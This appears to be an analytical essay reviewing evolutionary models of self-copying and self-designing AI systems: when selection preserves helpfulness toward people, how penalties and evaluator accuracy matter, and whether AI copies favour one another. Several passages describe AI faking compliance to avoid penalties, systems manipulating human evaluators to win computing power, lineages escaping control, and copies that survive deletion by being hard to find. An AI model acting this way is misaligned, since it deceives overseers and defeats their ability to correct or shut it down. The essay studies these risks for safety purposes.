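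Suppose helping costs an instance 10% of its normal earnings and the reward for helping is worth 20%. If people correctly judge whether an instance is aligned nine times in ten, an aligned instance averages 1 − 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 1.08 times normal earnings. A self-directed instance is rewarded by mistake one time in ten and averages 1 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 1.02. The aligned instance makes more copies, so helping spreads. If people judge correctly only seven times in ten, the aligned instance averages 1.04 and the self-directed one 1.06, and helping dies out unless something else supports it.

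In general, selection favours full alignment when *rB* is at least as large as *c*. In the first case *rB* is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, which is more than 0.10, and in the second it is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, which is less. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Accuracy determines how much of the reward goes to the lineages that helped, just as relatedness determines how much of the benefit goes to other carriers of the gene for helping.

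General gratitude is therefore not enough to preserve helpfulness. If helpful AI made humanity richer and people spent the extra money on AI of every kind, a lineage that had contributed nothing would gain as much as one that had made sacrifices to help. With *r* at 0, selection would eliminate the helpers no matter how much good they did.

### Help as insurance

Some alignment can survive even when its disadvantages outweigh its rewards. Instances of one lineage run on the same weights and often in the same data centres, so one fault or attack can disable them all at once. If people then restore the instances that had been helping, a lineage that includes some helpers will recover.

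Suppose helping brings no reward in normal times and reduces copying by 10%, and a failure disables the whole lineage in one generation out of 20. (A generation is one cycle of training and release, which might last between three months and a year.) People restore every helpful instance and no others, and the lineage can't restore itself. The table shows a lineage's size after 19 normal generations and then after one failure, compared with the size of a lineage with no helpers before the failure.

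| Share of instances that help people | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The lineage without helpers grows fastest until the failure destroys it, while the lineage in which everyone helps survives intact but grows slowly. The best share of helpers is half, which is the chance of a failure in each generation divided by the cost of helping (0.05 ÷ 0.10). If failures happened in only one generation in 50, the best share would fall to a fifth.

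Lineages with too few helpers shrink or die out during failures, and those with too many fall behind other lineages between failures. Lo and Zhao don't assume any AI understands this tradeoff.

### How the bargain breaks down

The insurance is worth less if people also restore instances that didn't help. With the same costs and failures, the best share of helpers drops from 50% to about 18% if people are right 80% of the time about whether an instance helped. Selection favours no help at all if their accuracy is below about 74%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

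The insurance is also worth less to a lineage that can repair itself. Even if people never misjudged, selection would eliminate helping once a lineage could restore its instances about 53% as well as people could. If failures occurred in one generation out of 50, that threshold would fall to 20%. AI could therefore lose this reason to help while it still partly depends on people and is worse than they are at repairs.

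A lineage might have to give up some growth to become independent, for instance by building its own backup systems. In that case, it would switch abruptly from earning protection by helping people to relying on its own backups. If people judge correctly 95% of the time and helping takes 10% of a lineage's resources, each unit spent on helping brings nine units of extra restoration. Selection favours helping until backups return more than that, and then favours spending on backups alone. A modest improvement in technology could therefore end the help.

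Independence can also grow without new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of instances and the AI population keeps growing, there is less human help available for each one. The lineage's own ability to recover then matters more by comparison, even though it has not changed.

Someone also has to judge which systems really helped, and everyone benefits from that work, including people who left it to others. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two heritable types and show that the careless type takes over if the benefits are shared equally. If the careful keep some of the benefits for themselves, they can win, but only if there are enough of them at the start to make AI behave better.

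This is the least convincing part of the model. Whether people check up on AI depends on laws, budgets and company policy, which can change within months, and hardly at all on genes. But the free-rider problem is real, because a company that pays for thorough testing bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit of a safer AI population. Governments can deal with problems like this by making everyone pay, as they do for food inspections.

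### Penalties and the end of control

While people still control most copying, they can also hold back the systems they distrust. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. People misjudge honest and selfish systems one time in ten, but they never punish systems that fake compliance or escape.

If the penalty takes away 10% of a system's growth, selfish systems still do best. At 30%, honest systems do best. At 90%, fakers do better than honest systems, because honest systems are penalized by mistake one time in ten, and at that level the mistakes reduce their growth more than faking would. With these figures, honest systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

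Alignment achieved through breeding also doesn't last by itself. Suppose people have bred a fully aligned population, but their control then ends and they do nothing further to favour helpful systems. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per generation relative to a selfish lineage, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰). This would take 25 to 30 years, which is fast in evolutionary terms but would give people some time to notice and respond.

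### Is some help enough?

An AI population can include aligned instances and still be bad for people. In the model, aligned instances increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it. If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least a third of the instances must be aligned for people to survive once AI vastly outnumbers them, but selection might stabilize the aligned share at only a fifth.

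The two populations also affect each other. More people can carry out more repairs, which makes helping more valuable to AI, and that help benefits people. A decline can reinforce itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao simulated a case that started with slightly too little help under 1,000 different sequences of failures. People reached safety within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one run that ended well, AI suffered five failures in the first human generation, compared with one in a run that ended in human decline. The early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI until people could make enough repairs for helping them to be worthwhile.

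Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the 52% figure depends entirely on numbers that nobody has measured, so it should not be read as a forecast. When they drew the main quantities at random from wide ranges, with no rewards in normal times and no self-repair, AI helped enough in only 2.4% of cases. Adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36%. It rose to 99.7% when they made failures frequent and judgement accurate, and when helping required little sacrifice and only a small amount of help was needed. These percentages describe only the ranges they chose, but the comparison still suggests that steady rewards for good behaviour are more dependable than gratitude after a disaster.

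The insurance result also requires that some instances of a lineage help while others don't. Identical copies in similar situations may well all do the same thing, in which case selection favours either full alignment or none. In the earlier example with perfect judgement, full alignment would then survive only while the lineage could repair itself less than about 16% as well as people could, rather than 53%. But acting together can also increase alignment, since a lineage with no ability to repair itself would be fully aligned instead of half aligned.

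### If people have nothing to give

Chassang considers a harder case, in which AI systems do all productive work and people no longer control them. People wrote only the principles, or "constitution", that each system starts with.

In his simulation, language models run farms that each grow either hops or barley. They have to trade to make beer, then decide how much to give to people and how much to spend on taking over more farms. After each round they revise their constitutions based on the results. Giving beer away never helps a farm expand, so no term like *B* favours giving it away.

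Farms that simply gave to people soon disappeared. Successive revisions weakened their principles or replaced them with advice about growth, and farms that kept more of their beer took over. Farms that also refused to trade with selfish farms lasted longer, because a selfish farm can't make beer alone. But when selfish farms became common, the farms that shunned them had few partners left and collapsed. Pragmatic farms did best. They shared with people and shunned selfish farms only while enough others did the same, and otherwise looked after their own survival.

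The farms police each other without people's help, but this relies on each farm being able to read its partner's constitution before trading. If a selfish farm could show a false one, it would get the trade and keep the beer. In the simulation, the pragmatic farms gave more and kept giving for longer than the others, but this doesn't show that they would do so indefinitely.

### AIs that design their successors

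People could lose influence over what AI becomes even without self-copying. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models the case in which people still allocate computing power, and so control which designs spread, but no longer control which designs exist.

A new design can differ from its parent in almost every respect, so Harris replaces the small random mutations of biology with a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier point. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose people quadruple the computing power of program A's immediate successors, then hold it constant in later generations. They hold program B's constant for the first generation, then double it in each later one. After five generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 4 and B's by a factor of 16. Selection thus favours systems that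 are good at designing good designers, even if they are unimpressive themselves.

If every program designed a slightly worse successor, the whole population would get worse, and people would have nothing better to choose. Harris proves that the population will instead approach the best achievable level if there is a limit to how much computing power people will give a program, and if every program has at least some fixed chance of proposing an exact copy of itself that goes on making exact copies. The copies preserve good designs when later ones are worse.

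But "best" here means best at getting computing power. Suppose people give each system up to 10 points for what it can do and up to 3 more for the impression it makes, which the system can manipulate. The most capable honest system gets 10 points and the most capable deceptive one gets 13. If systems receive computing power in proportion to their points, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.3 every generation. Starting from equal numbers, deceptive systems make up 93% of the total after ten generations. In Harris's model, selection ends up maximising both capability and deception.

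The proof assumes that a deceptive system is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. This could be wrong in either direction. If each point gained by deception lowered capability by two points, honest systems would outcompete deceptive ones. But skill at understanding people is useful both for serving them and for fooling them, so deception and capability might well go together. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and how they respond to what people do.

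Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. Systems might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. The proposal seems right for a job like proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to apply to medical advice or company strategy. And if one bad program can cause a disaster, it is little comfort that nearly all the others are excellent.

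### Does evolution without people have to be blind?

Boudry and Friederich argue, against Hendrycks, that selection is likely to produce selfishness only when it is blind. They add that the intelligent designer directing selection need not be human, because an AI that improved itself could also make large, deliberate changes.

Bostrom argues that an AI with a lasting goal has a reason to build successors that share it. This weakens the prediction that AI systems that copy themselves must become selfish, because a system that aimed to protect people would design successors with the same aim. But a system with a harmful goal would pass that on just as carefully. Either system would also have to control what its successors aim for, a problem that human developers have not solved.

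Foresight within each lineage doesn't prevent selection between lineages. Suppose ten AI systems design their successors carefully, and nine limit how fast their successors spread, to leave room for people. If the tenth sets no limit and nobody stops it, its successors will soon be the most numerous, even though nothing in the process was random. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's ecosystem scenario is similar, since no single breeder controls which systems compete. Boudry and Friederich accept that such cases are dangerous. They say superintelligent AI that "went feral", reproducing without supervision and competing for survival, would resist reprogramming and could gravely endanger human societies.

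So the designer's foresight matters most when there is one designer, or when designers can hold each other to an agreement, and least when many designers compete for the same computers.

### Would AIs side with each other?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that kin selection, the evolution of help between relatives, would turn AI against people, because AI systems are much more like each other than like us and would favour their own kind. He adds that we are more closely related to cows than to AI, and wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

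He correctly concludes that kinship gives AI no reason to protect people. (He states the condition for kin selection backwards, but his argument doesn't depend on this error.) His claim that kinship would unite AI systems against people is doubtful, because relatedness (*r*) is not overall similarity. People share most of their genes with strangers and many with cows. Their relatedness to both is about 0, yet they treat strangers and cows very differently.

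Suppose 500 servers run copies of model A and 500 run copies of model B. One copy of A gives up its server, which makes two others available. If two new copies of A get them, A gains one server overall, and selection favours the sacrifice. If the two servers go to AI systems at random, A gets one back on average and B gains one, so A falls behind. Kin selection therefore favours helping copies of the same model, not AI systems in general. B competes with A for servers, so A benefits more from a person who repairs its servers than from B.

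Copies within a lineage could be extremely loyal to one another. Exact copies have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, like the cells of a body, so selection could favour a copy that let people delete it to save two others. Unlike an animal, a copy need not fear death as long as enough other copies survive. This loyalty would last only until one copy changed, like a cancer cell, in a way that made it spread at the others' expense.

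Copies of a model can also cooperate or compete for reasons unrelated to kinship. Two copies that are both trying to make a company's software work can help each other, but two that are each trying to get the highest score are rivals, even though their weights are identical. Shared training or persuasion, rather than selection for copying, could explain why the Hugging Face agents put the group's experiments ahead of their own tasks, even though this may resemble the self-sacrifice of worker ants.

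Hendrycks's argument from reciprocity, in which one party helps another because it expects help in return, is better. AI systems might have much to offer each other, while people would have less and less to offer them. He compares this to how we seldom bother to cooperate with ravens. This could divide AI from people whether or not any AI systems were kin. But as Lo and Zhao's model shows, people would still have something to offer for as long as AI needed them to make repairs.

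### Familiar text or loyalty?

Some experiments find that language models favour AI-written text. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above those of other models or people, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it preferred that writing. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, research papers and films based on short descriptions. The models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than human participants did.

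A model's preference for text by similar models could be unfair to people who write their own job applications, but it isn't evidence of loyalty. Models can predict such text unusually easily. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave predictable text higher marks than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A preference for predictable text would extend to a person who wrote in the same style, and would disappear if an AI wrote in an unfamiliar one.

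A model's loyalty to its copies would be clearer in a test that didn't involve judging text, because the model couldn't favor a copy just for liking its writing. For example, an experimenter could let a model keep either a copy of itself or a different but equally useful system running, and see whether it would accept a worse result on its own task to save the copy. Even then, the experimenter would have to rule out that the model was imitating stories about robots that protect each other. A preference for its own copies would be evidence of kin selection only if earlier models with that preference had spread more widely because of it. There has been little opportunity for that, since developers have so far chosen which models to copy.

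### A conflict more like a child's

A self-copying AI lineage would conflict with people over computers, electricity and money, and over whether people could find and delete it. These disputes would be much broader than those over a shutdown or a test score. Unlike a mother seal, who has a stake in her pup's survival, people would have no stake in the survival of a lineage that had escaped them unless it did something useful for them.

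A lineage of self-copying AIs would share no genes with people, so relatedness wouldn't limit what it took from them, but it might still need them, as a young pup needs its mother. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that can't repair itself never drives people to extinction. As the human population falls, people restore fewer AI instances after each failure, the AI population collapses, and the human population recovers. This protection allows a great deal of harm before the recovery, and it disappears if AI learns to maintain itself.

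The conflict would also be harder to remove than with an AI that developers still controlled, because they could not retrain copies they couldn't find, and each attempt to delete the copies would select for those that are hardest to find. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies are easy to find and 100 are hard, and a search deletes 99% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Of the 59 copies left, 50 are hard to find, up from 10% of the total to 85%. If the remaining copies then spread again, the next search will catch far fewer. Developers would therefore have to prevent the first escape or find every copy soon after it.
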